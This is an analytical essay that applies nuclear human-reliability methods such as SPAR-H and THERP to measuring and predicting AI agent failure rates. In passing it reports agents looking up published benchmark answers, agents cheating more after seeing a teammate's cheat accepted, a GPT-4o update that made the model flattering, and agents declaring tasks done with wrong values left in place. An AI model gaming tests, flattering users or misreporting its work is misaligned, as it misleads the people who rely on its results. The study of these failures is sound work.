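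Other factors matched THERP less closely. THERP has no entry for complexity, so the developers used its figures for alarms that sound at the same time. The HEP is 0.001 for three alarms, 0.002 for four and 0.005 for six, which gave multipliers of 1, 2 and 5. For missing procedures, a THERP table about checking work implied a multiplier of only 2, but the 1995 version of SPAR-H used 10. The 2005 version matched the factor to a different THERP table and used 50.

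Where THERP had nothing suitable, the developers used HEART, another method called CREAM, or their own judgment. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the multipliers for better-than-nominal conditions are not directly linked to THERP or to empirical data. They also warn that the effects may not multiply and that the factors may overlap. A later section covers how well HRA forecasts have matched human performance.

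### Double counting

Because the factors overlap, an analyst can penalize the same cause more than once. If a crew has only five minutes to act, an analyst might mark down both available time and stress, because the deadline is stressful. Whaley and colleagues advise analysts to decide which factor is the main driver and penalize only that one, unless another factor has a separate effect.

Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022), in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*, estimated how much of one factor's multiplier is due to other factors that tend to occur with it. They used correlations that other researchers had calculated from trouble reports at Korean nuclear plants, which were 0.588 between stress and complexity and 0.651 between available time and stress. They assumed that the data behind a multiplier of 5 for high complexity came from situations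 in which stress also tended to be high. Under that assumption, part of the 5 is due to stress, and the multiplier for complexity alone falls to 2.59.

By the same calculation, the multiplier for extreme stress falls from 5 to 2.59. A task with both problems would have a combined multiplier of about 6.7 instead of 25. The exact figures depend on strong assumptions, including that the multipliers follow a normal distribution. Conditions may also occur together more or less often in reports of trouble than in ordinary work.

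Conditions can also combine to raise the chance of error more than multiplying their separate effects would suggest. In *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, Groth used factor analysis to look for "error contexts", sets of conditions that together raise the probability of error more than the conditions acting alone. An analyst who always reduces the combined multiplier to allow for overlap would underestimate the risk in those cases.

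This problem is easier to solve with agents because an operator can assign conditions to runs at random, so that half of the runs with vague instructions have a long context and half have a short one. The conditions are then uncorrelated, and the regression can separate their effects. In logs from ordinary use, difficult jobs tend to produce long contexts, so a regression may attribute failures to the context when the difficulty of the job caused them.

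### What corresponds to each factor in an agent?

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts human-factors methods from fields such as aviation to explain how agents cause harm. It divides the causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors include training data, the system prompt and the scaffolding (the paper's term for the harness). Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the available information. Both contribute to cognitive errors, which are failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action execution.

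SPAR-H's factors mostly match the system and contextual groups in Ezell and colleagues' framework. That framework is meant for investigating incidents and contains no probabilities. One cause can appear in two groups if that helps an investigator find a remedy, so an operator who turned both entries into multipliers would count the cause twice.

For measured effects, the best source is Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. This Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. In separate tests they reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools and their data, and made some tool calls fail. The score for each test is the agent's success rate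 under the changed condition divided by its normal success rate, with a maximum of 1. Princeton's online tracker lists the scores for all 15 agents:

| Changed condition | Lowest score | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Changed tool and data formats | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Injected tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

#### Available time

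The closest counterpart to a crew's available time is the agent's budget of turns, tokens or computation. If the budget runs out before the agent can finish, failure is certain, as it is for a crew with inadequate time. The comparison is weaker when there is plenty to spare. SPAR-H divides the error probability by 100 when a crew has more than twice the time it needs, but an agent may stop at its first answer and leave the rest of its budget unused.

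Ezell and colleagues note that agents can do better with more computation, such as through repeated attempts or longer reasoning, but they give no multiplier. The Princeton tests don't provide one either, because every agent had the same limit of ten minutes per GAIA task and five minutes per τ-bench task. In those tests, Gemini and many Claude models took far more actions on hard GAIA tasks than on easy ones, so a budget that is generous for most jobs may be barely adequate for the hard ones. An operator could measure the effect of the budget by running the same stage with limits of 10, 20 and 40 turns.

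#### Stress

The stress factor in SPAR-H has no good counterpart in AI agents. It covers fear for one's safety or job, excessive workload, and surroundings such as heat and noise. Only workload clearly applies to an agent, and the operator can count that as complexity or as a cluttered context. Urgent or threatening language in a prompt might change a model's behavior, but it is easier to test as a difference in the instructions. The operator can therefore leave the stress multiplier at 1.

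#### Complexity

The complexity factor from human reliability analysis applies to AI agents with little change. GAIA sorts its tasks into three levels, from those that need one or two steps to those that need six or more, and all the models did worse on the harder levels. However, a stage's measured failure rate already includes the effect of its usual complexity, so a separate multiplier is useful only if jobs vary in complexity, for example if some customers have one account and others have twelve.

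#### Experience and training

SPAR-H rates a worker's experience as low if it is less than about six months. The equivalent for an agent is how well its training covered this kind of task. Operators usually can't inspect the training data, but they can compare how the agent does on similar tasks that differ in familiarity, such as writing code with a popular public library and with one that only their own company uses. They can also compare the same task in different languages. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation in which models succeeded at tasks in English and failed at the same tasks in other languages, although those models are too old for the results to be a guide to current ones.

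Public benchmarks measure familiarity poorly because the answers may be available. The Princeton team found many cases of agents going straight to a website that hosted the GAIA answers, and blocked common sites of this kind before the final tests.

#### Procedures

An agent's instructions are the equivalent of a human worker's written procedures, and the rewording test measures one of their qualities. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. For example, a question about the population of a capital city became a lowercase fragment ending in "pls". Each version was supposed to keep all the original information.

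The median score of 0.87 means a typical agent lost about one success in eight. Converting the scores to odds gives multipliers from about 1.1 to 1.8. These are approximate because the tracker combines the two benchmarks, and they probably understate the effect on individual tasks because of the pooling explained above. The nearest SPAR-H rating is "available, but poor", with a multiplier of 5. The test did not cover instructions that leave out something the agent needs, for which SPAR-H's multiplier is 20.

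Converting the scores to odds multipliers also changes which agents look fragile. The agent with the lowest score, 0.76, normally succeeded on 52.8% of tasks, so rewording multiplied its odds of failure by about 1.7. Another agent scored 0.85 but normally succeeded on 79.1% of tasks, so its multiplier was slightly higher, at about 1.8. For a workflow built from stages that usually succeed, the odds multiplier is more informative than the score.

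Rewording barely affected most of the leading models on τ-bench, but it made several do much worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent on τ-bench has only a few valid sequences of actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited damage. On GAIA, the same misreading can lead the agent to run a completely different web search.

#### Interface

An agent's tools are its instruments and controls. The Princeton team tested the effect of changing them by renaming fields (such as `flight_number` to `flightNumber`), changing date and time formats, and wrapping responses in an extra layer of structure. The median score was 0.96. This test measures tolerance of change more than the quality of the interface. A plant operator who has used one panel for years may reach for the wrong switch after a redesign, whereas an agent reads its tool descriptions afresh in each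 run. Ambiguous field names or missing error messages could do much more harm than renamed fields.

In the tool-fault test, the software injected faults, including timeouts, server errors and truncated responses, into 20% of calls. In the published pseudocode, it retries a faulty call up to three times before returning an error, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 of the faults, or 10.5%, remain after all three retries. If the experiments followed this code, the agents received errors on about 2% of their calls. The retries may be much of the reason that eight of the 15 agents scored 1.00.

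#### Fitness for duty

Human fitness covers illness, distraction and fatigue, the most common of these in event reports. An agent doesn't get tired, but its performance can decline as its context (the text the model has to process) becomes longer and more cluttered. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tests the effect of length separately from clutter. Performance fell even when blank space replaced the irrelevant text, and even when all the relevant evidence came directly before the question. Asking the model to recite the evidence before solving the problem helped, because it turned a long-context task into a short-context one.

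More context isn't always harmful, however. *When Context Hurts* (2026) tested teams of five agents based on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on ten design tasks with 20 trials per condition. Added context improved results on convergent tasks (roughly, those with a narrow range of good solutions). A single multiplier for context length can't represent this dependence on the kind of work. An operator could run a stage with its normal input, then with blank padding added, then with the same amount of realistic clutter instead. Comparing the failure rates would show how much of the damage comes from length and how much from distraction.

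Unlike a tired operator, an agent can restart with a fresh context at any time, although it may lose information it needs. A long context may also contain the agent's earlier mistakes, which makes later steps depend on earlier ones.

#### Work processes

In a plant, work processes include supervision, communication and shift handovers. An agent's harness has a similar role. It controls what the model sees, passes information between agents and schedules checks. Ezell and colleagues describe a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because its harness doesn't show it all of the error messages.

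A single harness fault can make an agent fail every task of a certain kind. While auditing their own GAIA harness, the Princeton team found that one missing software import had made the agent fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet, and they fixed it before the final tests. SPAR-H's multiplier of 5 for an action under poor work processes is far too small for a fault like this, and an operator should repair the fault instead. The fault could also count as a missing interface, so an analyst would have to choose one of the two factors.

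How a harness shares information can also have a large effect. In Vaid's experiments, seeing a teammate's cheat accepted multiplied an agent's odds of cheating by about 32. The Princeton study used only one harness per benchmark, so it can't show how ordinary errors vary with the harness. The study warns that other harnesses could give quite different results.

### Do the effects multiply?

Rabanser and colleagues changed one condition at a time, so their results don't show what happens when an agent gets a badly worded request and an unfamiliar tool in the same run. Their breakdown of GAIA by difficulty is a weak test of whether a condition multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor on easy and hard tasks. If a changed format multiplied those odds by 1.5 at every level, success would fall from 90% to 86% on easy tasks and from 50% to 40% on hard ones, giving Princeton scores of 0.95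 and 0.80. The actual scores for tool faults and changed formats stayed fairly stable across the levels, which doesn't fit a constant multiplier very well. But most of these scores were so close to 1 that a pattern would have been hard to see.

In at least one reported case, changes that seemed harmless separately may have caused trouble together. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that several changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have caused the problem in combination. This is a hypothesis about training, and it may not apply to an agent's working conditions.

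An operator can test for such combinations directly. Suppose a stage fails 5% of the time normally, 10% with vague instructions and 12% with a long context. Vague instructions then multiply the odds of failure by about 2.1, and a long context multiplies them by about 2.6. If the two effects multiply, the stage should fail about 22% of the time under both conditions. A measured failure rate of 35% would mean that the odds of failure are about 1.9 times what the separate effects predict.

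This test needs many runs. With 1,000 runs in each of the four conditions, the 95% margin of error on that further factor is roughly 1.5 times in either direction. The operator could detect a factor of 1.9 but could easily miss one of 1.3. Eight conditions make 28 pairs, so it makes sense to test only the pairs that often occur together in the workflow.

### Can multipliers be reused?

The Princeton scores vary too much between models to transfer safely from one to another. Rewording reduced one agent's successes by 4% and another's by 24%. Larger models were generally more robust, but developers have since replaced even the newest models in the study. Changing the task can matter as much as changing the model, as the difference between GAIA and τ-bench shows. An operator who upgrades the model should at least repeat the tests for the conditions that had the largest effects.

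The nuclear multipliers fit even worse. They describe trained people who normally have written procedures, and several come from figures for particular control room tasks. Researchers adapting SPAR-H to petroleum operations, where people still do the work, recommended against using its interface factor unchanged.

Applying SPAR-H's multipliers to an agent's measured failure rate can give absurd results. Suppose an agent completes a stage 95% of the time from a one-sentence goal, with no written procedure. SPAR-H's multiplier for missing procedures is 50, which would raise the predicted failure rate from 5% to 72%. But the operator measured the 5% without a procedure, so that is the nominal condition for this stage and the correct multiplier is 1. Before estimating any multipliers, the operator needs to record the conditions of the baseline runs, including the prompt, tools, context length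 and harness version.

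## How does the result of one step change the odds at the next?

An agent that saves a report in the wrong folder is likely to have trouble at the next step, when it has to find the report and send it to a customer. HRA makes a separate adjustment for what happened earlier in the task, because adjusting each step's error rate for working conditions doesn't capture this effect.

THERP defines five levels of dependence between tasks. The analyst chooses one for each pair of successive tasks by judging how closely the tasks are connected in function, place and time. The equations in Swain and Guttmann's handbook then give the probability that the later task fails if the earlier one failed. In the table, $k$ is the later task's error probability without any influence from the earlier one.

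| Level | Probability of failure after a failure | $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $k$ | 0 |
| Low | $(1+19k)/20$ | 1/20 |
| Moderate | $(1+6k)/7$ | 1/7 |
| High | $(1+k)/2$ | 1/2 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the five equations into one:

$$P(\text{fail} \mid \text{previous failed}) = a + (1-a)k$$

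Here $a$ is the degree of dependence. The result is a weighted average of 1 (certain failure) and the ordinary error rate, with $a$ as the weight on 1.

If every step is required, an operator needs to know how likely the agent is to succeed after a success. Suppose both steps have the same overall error rate $k$. The share of runs that fail at both steps is $k \times [a+(1-a)k]$. Subtracting this from $k$ leaves the runs that fail only at the second step, which simplifies to $k(1-a)(1-k)$. Dividing by the $1-k$ of runs that passed the first step gives a failure rate of $(1-a)k$ after a success. Therefore

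$$P(\text{succeed} \mid \text{previous succeeded}) = a + (1-a)(1-k)$$

This has the same form as the equation for failures, with the same $a$. For a task of 20 required steps, each with an overall success rate of 95% and each depending only on the step before it, the results are:

| Level | Failure after a failure | Failure after a success | Whole-task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5.0% | 5.0% | 36% |
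| Low | 9.8% | 4.8% | 38% |
| Moderate | 18.6% | 4.3% | 41% |
| High | 52.5% | 2.5% | 59% |
| Complete | 100% | 0% | 95% |

Whole-task success rises with dependence, even if the agent's failure rate at each step stays at 5%. With complete dependence, 5% of runs fail at all 20 steps and the other 95% succeed at all 20. One failure is enough to make a run fail, so further failures in the same run don't lower the whole-task success rate.

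Nuclear analysts usually worry about dependence because it makes safeguards more likely to fail together. A plant gives its crew several ways to prevent an accident, and serious damage occurs only if all of them fail. If two such actions each fail once in 1,000 attempts, both fail once in a million attempts if they are independent, but about once in 2,000 if they are highly dependent.

Analysts also tend to apply dependence only after a failure. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) notes that current practice doesn't let a success lower the failure probability of later actions. Under this convention, the error rate after a success stays at 5%, so whole-task success is 36% at every level of dependence. Dependence instead raises the overall error rate at later steps above 5%. An operator therefore has to know whether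 a measured 5% error rate covers all attempts at a step or only those that follow a success.

### Shared difficulty

Step failures can be correlated even when no step affects another, because steps in the same task share its difficulty. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with an error rate of 0.1% per step, and half are hard, with an error rate of 10%. Within each group, the steps are independent. Over 20 steps, the agent completes $0.999^{20}$, or 98%, of the easy tasks and $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, of the hard ones. It completes 55% overall, but raising the average step success rate, 94.95%, to the 20th power gives only 35%.

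The agent's logs would show dependence between the steps, because the agent fails at a step 9.9% of the time after a failed step and 4.8% of the time after a successful one. The first failure indicates that the task is probably hard, but it doesn't cause the second.

These figures correspond to an $a$ of about 5%, which is THERP's low level. But with that value, the step-by-step calculation predicts a success rate of 37%, far below the true 55%. The calculation uses only the result of the previous step, but every further success makes it more likely that the task is easy. After 19 successes in a row, the agent has only a 1.3% chance of failing at the twentieth step.

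The operator can avoid this error by running each task several times, multiplying the step success rates within each task, and then averaging the products across tasks. Averaging before multiplying lowers the estimate from 55% to 35%.

### When one error leads to another

In propagation, an early error itself makes later steps harder. Suppose an agent gets 2% of steps wrong until its first error and 20% afterward. It completes $0.98^{20}$, or 67%, of 20-step tasks without an error. An operator who averages over every step in the logs would find an error rate of about 5% and predict a success rate of about 35%. This is too low because most of the errors occur in runs that have already failed.

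Propagation makes the prediction too high when the first error passes its own stage's test, as with the badly chosen column type in the database migration. Suppose each stage passes 98% of the time from a clean start, but 3% of these passes leave a flaw that the test misses. Once there is a flaw, each later stage passes only 80% of the time. Multiplying the clean-start rates over 20 stages again gives 67%, but the agent would pass all 20 stages in only 43% of runs.

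The direction of the error therefore depends on how the operator measured the step success rates. Multiplying rates averaged over full runs tends to underestimate the task's success rate, whether the steps are linked by shared difficulty or by flaws that carry over from one to the next. Multiplying rates measured from clean starts can overestimate it if flaws from earlier steps go unnoticed. Both errors can occur in one workflow and partly cancel out, so a product that matches the observed success rate doesn't prove that the steps are independent.

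### Limits that hold under any dependence

Even without knowing anything about dependence, an operator can put limits on whole-task success. The task can't succeed more often than its weakest step. It also can't fail more often than the sum of the step failure rates, which is what happens if no run contains more than one failure. If $p_i$ is the success rate at step $i$, then

$$1-\sum_i (1-p_i) \;\le\; P(\text{all steps succeed}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

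When the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero. For 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the limits are 0% and 95%, a range too wide to be much help. At 99.5% per step, the limits are 90% and 99.5%, and the prediction assuming independent steps is 90.5%. When steps are this reliable, multiplying their success probabilities gives a result close to the lower limit.

Whole-task success reaches the lower limit only if a failure at one step prevents failures at the others. Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, call it negative dependence when one failure makes another less likely. In their example, an operator who fails to start one pump is then more likely to start the next one correctly. THERP has no equation for negative dependence.

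These limits hold only if each $p_i$ is the step's success rate in the full run, counted over all runs. In the example with hidden flaws, the clean-start rate of 98% gives a lower limit of 60%, but the agent succeeds only 43% of the time. If the observed success rate is clearly below the lower limit, an operator can conclude that the steps succeed less often in full runs than in separate tests.

THERP's equations can violate the laws of probability in a similar way. Herberger and Boring consider an event with a 70% probability followed by one with a 4% probability. The second event can occur in at most 0.04/0.7, or 5.7%, of the cases in which the first occurs, but THERP's equation for complete dependence gives 100%. They prove that the equations are consistent from the earlier step to the later one and back only if the two error rates are equal. The contradiction disappears if $k$ is the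 later step's error rate without dependence and its overall error rate can rise. But an operator then can't use the average error rate from the logs as $k$, because that average already includes the effects of dependence.

### Why logs can't identify the cause

*SWE-agent* (2024), a paper on an early coding agent, reports a pattern that looks like propagation. When the agent, running on GPT-4 Turbo, tried to edit a file, it eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time. After one failed edit, its chance of eventually succeeding fell to 57.2%. The failed edit may have confused the agent, or the file may have been hard to edit in the first place.

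The same problem affects *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026), which models agents that retry a software task with the failed attempt still in their context. If the attempts were independent, the agents would complete 98.6% of tasks within three tries, but they completed only 81.2%. Yang explains the gap by assuming that the error rate per step is 7.1 times as high after a failed attempt.

Shared difficulty could produce the same result. The 98.6% implies that about 76% of single attempts succeed. Suppose the agent can never solve 18.8% of the tasks and solves each of the others in 93.5% of attempts. Its single-attempt success rate is still about 76%, and it solves 81.2% of tasks within three tries, even though a failed attempt doesn't lower the odds of the next one. Yang's figures are therefore compatible with both strong propagation and no propagation.

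Successes cluster too. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered from 57% of later errors overall, but from 76% of those of the same type as an earlier error. An agent may learn from its first recovery, or some types of error may be easier to fix.

### Experiments with edited histories

To measure propagation, researchers have to change an agent's history while keeping the task the same. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this with a simple task. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, it receives a word and has to add its number to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so an early mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong.

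Most of the models were almost perfect at the first turn but became less accurate as the conversation continued. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100.

Part of the decline came from length alone, since accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value even with an error-free history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all earlier answers were correct, but they still got worse as the proportion of errors in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will continue a series of mistakes with another mistake.

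Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they didn't refer back to those answers in their reasoning. Leading models now usually reason before acting, so they may be less vulnerable than the results for the other models suggest. But a real agent often has to rely on its earlier work, and adding numbers doesn't test what happens when that work is wrong.

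Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from more realistic benchmarks and estimated that roughly 20% of failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled this effect. These are rough judgments about runs that failed, and some agents may have been repeating a mistake because the task was too hard.

More recent experiments have found similar effects, mainly in small or open-weight models. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), showing small coding models their own failed attempt reduced their success rate by 6.1 percentage points. Showing them a similar amount of code from correct solutions to other tasks had no effect, which suggests that the failed attempt, not the longer prompt, caused the drop. The effect disappeared at 7 billion parameters, the largest size in the study.

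*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on difficult multiple-choice science questions after placing wrong answers in their context. When the models answered incorrectly, they repeated one of those answers more than 75% of the time. If the context contained several wrong answers, many repeats would occur by chance, because each question has only three wrong options.

Errors can also become more common late in a run without any earlier error. An exploratory analysis in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) counts only steps with no earlier errors. On one machine, the model made 3 errors in 2,682 steps before step 200 and 5 errors in 385 steps after it. Results on a second machine were similar. With so few errors, the size of the increase is very uncertain, but an operator can't assume that earlier errors caused a late rise in the error rate.

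### The error in the history and the error in the world

An agent's mistake usually leaves two traces, one in its history and one in the files or databases it has changed. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested the effect of each trace separately with two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They used a benchmark in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, by looking up each value with tools. They froze 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value. They then edited the history and let one of the two models take over.

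In one version, a note identified the mistake and gave the correct value. The new model then got 66% of its next targets (usually three squares of the grid) right, compared with 51% after an uninformative note of the same length. In another version, the researchers rewrote the history so that the first agent appeared to have entered the correct value. The wrong value was still in the grid, and the share of correct targets fell from 50% to 44%. The wrong entry was one of the targets in most of these runs, so part of the drop may have come from the model treating that entry as already correct.

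A message that a step succeeded can raise or lower an agent's chance of completing the whole task, depending on whether the message is true. Another experiment, using tasks in everyday apps, independently varied whether a database contained a change and whether a receipt reported that the change had worked. When the change was missing, whole-task success was 28% with a success receipt, compared with 45% with a failure receipt. When the change was present, a success receipt raised whole-task success from 38% to 49%.

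False success messages also occur without editing. In 393 of the 1,074 grid runs that agents declared finished, the grid contained a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed as set. But in the app tasks, all 72 writes reported as successful that the researchers checked had taken effect. The rate of hidden errors depends heavily on the tools and the task, so an operator has to measure it for each workflow.

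Removing a mistake from an agent's history doesn't necessarily help, even when the history is causing further mistakes. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), models with at most 1.7 billion parameters were more likely to repeat a failed tool call when the history included the call and its error message. But when the models carried out whole tasks, deleting the failed step made them repeat it most often and didn't raise their success rate, according to Pakhomov and colleagues' summary.

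### How strong is dependence in people?

THERP's values of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 had no documented basis, and the handbook recommended updating them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park tried to estimate $a$ from student operators who raised a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. Solving the dependence equation for $a$ gives

$$a = \frac{m - wk}{w(1-k)}$$

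where $w$ is the number of students who failed at the earlier action and $m$ is the number who failed at both.

The eight example pairs of actions have values of $a$ from 20% to 100%. Five of the eight are about 50% or higher, which would put them at THERP's high dependence level or above. But each estimate is based on 12 to 16 trials, in which only one or two students failed at both actions.

Selection probably inflated these values. The study's 11 actions could form 55 pairs, and any pair without a joint failure would have an estimated $a$ of zero, but none of the eight examples is such a pair. The small number of failures also rules out low estimates above zero. If five students fail at the earlier action, the smallest nonzero estimate is 20%, when one of them fails again. With fewer initial failures it is even higher, so data like these couldn't have produced an estimate of 5% even if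 that were the true value.

The choice of $k$ adds to the problem. Yang and Park set $k$ to SPAR-H's nominal value of 0.001 because they couldn't measure an error rate free of dependence. The students failed at the earlier actions in these pairs between 6% and 33% of the time. If a later action has a 20% error rate on its own, one failure among five students is the number expected without any dependence, but the formula with $k = 0.001$ still gives an $a$ of 20%.

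The evidence for dependence is stronger for one pair of neighboring steps on the same screen. Of the about 15 students who carried out both steps, two failed at the first, and the same two failed at the second. If the steps were independent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 105, although such a coincidence is less surprising when there are up to 55 pairs to choose from. Even if the dependence is real, the first failure may not have caused the second. The two students may have been weaker than the others, which would be another case of shared difficulty.

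Yang and Park also examined which features of a pair predicted a higher $a$. Dependence was weaker when the two actions took place on different screens and stronger when they involved different kinds of mental activity. Yang and Park suggest that the latter pairs may belong to one continuous piece of work, such as a diagnosis followed by the action it calls for. Judging from the p-values, this analysis used a few dozen pairs, but it has the same problem with $k$. Yang and Park call the results preliminary and are collecting more data.

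### A persistent wrong picture of the situation

THERP analysts normally treat small actions, such as pressing buttons and turning switches, as dependent, and must justify assuming independence. SPAR-H uses the same five levels for whole human failure events. Whaley and colleagues argue that two such events are probably independent, and should be presumed so, unless the same misunderstanding of the situation underlies both. For example, a crew that wrongly believes a tank is full may skip every action intended to refill it.

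To treat two failures as dependent, the analyst needs a reason why the crew's wrong belief would persist from one action to the next, such as missing or misleading feedback, or a crew that distrusts its instruments. It isn't enough that the same crew performs both actions in quick succession. New information can correct the belief and break the dependence, and a success between the two failures may indicate that this has happened.

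Agents can also keep a wrong belief for many turns. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. A step-by-step analysis might count 81 failures, but they all came from the agent's belief that it had asked the right person.

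The study covers 95 failed runs by teams of agents, annotated by a language model. The original fault typically appeared 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on the evidence. Because every run had failed, the study can't show how often agents notice such evidence and correct themselves. It does suggest that new information breaks dependence less reliably for an agent than SPAR-H assumes for a trained crew.

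### Dependence as a change in working conditions

Kichline and colleagues describe how the IDHEAS methods replace the general levels of dependence with specific questions about what the first failure changed. They distinguish three types of dependence:

- **Consequential:** the first failure changes the situation, for example by leaving less time for the next action.
- **Cognitive:** the two actions rely on the same information or mental model.
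- **Resource-sharing:** the two actions need the same limited staff, tools or supplies.

The analyst looks for these effects wherever two events involve the same systems, people, location or procedure, or happen close together in time. Each of these conditions has a plausible counterpart in an agent's work. Two stages may use the same database, context, working folder or instructions. They may also share a limit on turns, so an agent that spends 35 of its 40 turns on the first stage has too few left for the second.

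For a quick estimate, the analyst assigns each effect an impact value $P_d$ and combines these with $P_2$, the second event's error probability without dependence:

$$P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first failed}) = 1 - (1-P_2)\prod_i (1-P_{d,i})$$

Suppose an agent normally fails at a stage 5% of the time. An earlier failure leaves it with a misleading summary (impact 10%) and a shortage of turns (impact 3%). The failure probability becomes $1 - 0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.97$, or about 17%.

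With a single impact value, this formula is THERP's with $P_d$ in place of $a$. IDHEAS differs in how the analyst gets that number. For the example above, an analyst using THERP might write "moderate dependence", while one using IDHEAS identifies the misleading summary as the larger problem, which the operator can then fix.

The analyst can discount an effect if they have good reason to think it doesn't apply. Time pressure, for instance, has a negligible effect if the crew has at least four times as long as the second action requires. If both actions follow the same faulty procedure and nobody has a chance to notice the fault, the analyst assumes complete dependence. A success between the two events breaks the dependence, but only if it is relevant. For an agent, passing a formatting check is irrelevant to whether it opened the right customer's record.

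### Treating a shared cause as one event

Adjusting every pair of events separately is laborious in a large analysis. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) reports that traditional methods can produce tens of thousands of combinations to evaluate. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, published an alternative in 2025. In this method, the analyst groups actions that could all fail for the same reason, describes that reason in a short narrative, and adds it to the model as a single event that makes the whole group fail. In April 2026, peer reviewers found no fundamental flaws in the method but asked for more documentation of how to identify the groups.

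This approach suits an agent that applies one interpretation of its instructions to many steps. If $c$ is the probability of a shared error and $e$ is the probability of a separate error at each of $n$ steps, the chance of completing the task is

$$(1-c)(1-e)^n$$

Suppose each of an agent's 20 steps fails 5% of the time overall, but in 4% of runs the agent misreads the instructions and every step fails. In the other runs, each step fails only about 1% of the time. The agent then completes the task in 78% of all runs, compared with 36% if the steps failed independently. The operator can look for shared causes by running the same task repeatedly and counting the failed steps in each run. If most runs have no failures and a few have nearly 20, a shared cause is likely.

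To measure propagation, the operator can run a later stage from two saved states that are identical except that one contains a typical error from an earlier stage. If the stage fails 5% of the time from the clean state and 24% of the time from the flawed one, $a$ is $(0.24-0.05)/0.95$, or 0.2. The flawed state has to contain the error in both the history and the files, because the agent will encounter both in a real run. The operator also needs to know how often such errors get past the earlier stage's test, because a large $a$ has little effect on the task if they rarely do.

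## How much do checking and recovery reduce failure?

In HRA, a recovery factor is anything that helps someone catch and correct an error in time. Examples include a colleague who checks the work, an alarm, and a later step that can't begin until the earlier one is complete.

For checks by a colleague, Swain and Guttmann estimate how often the checker misses an error:

| Type of check | Errors missed |
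|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 10% |
| Routine check without written materials | 20% |
| One-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 5% |
| Hands-on check, such as taking a measurement | 1% |
| Another routine check of work someone has already checked | 50% |

They had no data on checkers in nuclear plants. They extrapolated from their experience in weapons production and from studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects. Inspectors did worst when defects were rare, when their role was passive, and when they had to look for several kinds of defect at once.

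Swain and Guttmann warn that a checker who trusts the operator expects correct work and will often miss an error in plain view. Later checkers have even less reason to expect a mistake, so the analyst gives no credit for more than two checkers. In an experiment at an electronics plant, the first inspection found 45% of the defects, the next two found about 15% more each, and inspections after the sixth found essentially none. The analyst also gives little or no credit for people checking their own work.

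All these figures apply only if the check takes place. At one assembly plant, an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque for a bolt and watch the meter while a worker tightened it. Instead, the inspector asked the worker for the torque, and the worker watched the inspector rather than the meter until the inspector said "OK, that's it". An analyst who assumed this check caught 90% of errors would have underestimated the failure probability by a factor of ten.

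### Alarms and other cues

Bell and Swain recommend adding recovery factors last, and only for the accident sequences that contribute most to the plant's risk. In their coolant example, the crew must act when the water in a storage tank falls to six feet. The two operators in the control room forget to act about 1% of the time. A low-water alarm may remind them, but ten alarms are sounding at once, and the crew misses any given one 5% of the time. The alarm cuts the probability that the error goes uncorrected from about 1% to 0.05%.

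The whole task's failure probability falls much less, from 8.2% to 7.3%, because the alarm doesn't affect the other errors. Making two displays easier to read lowers it to 4.2%. An agent's operator may likewise reduce failures more by fixing the stage that fails most often than by adding a check to a stage that rarely fails.

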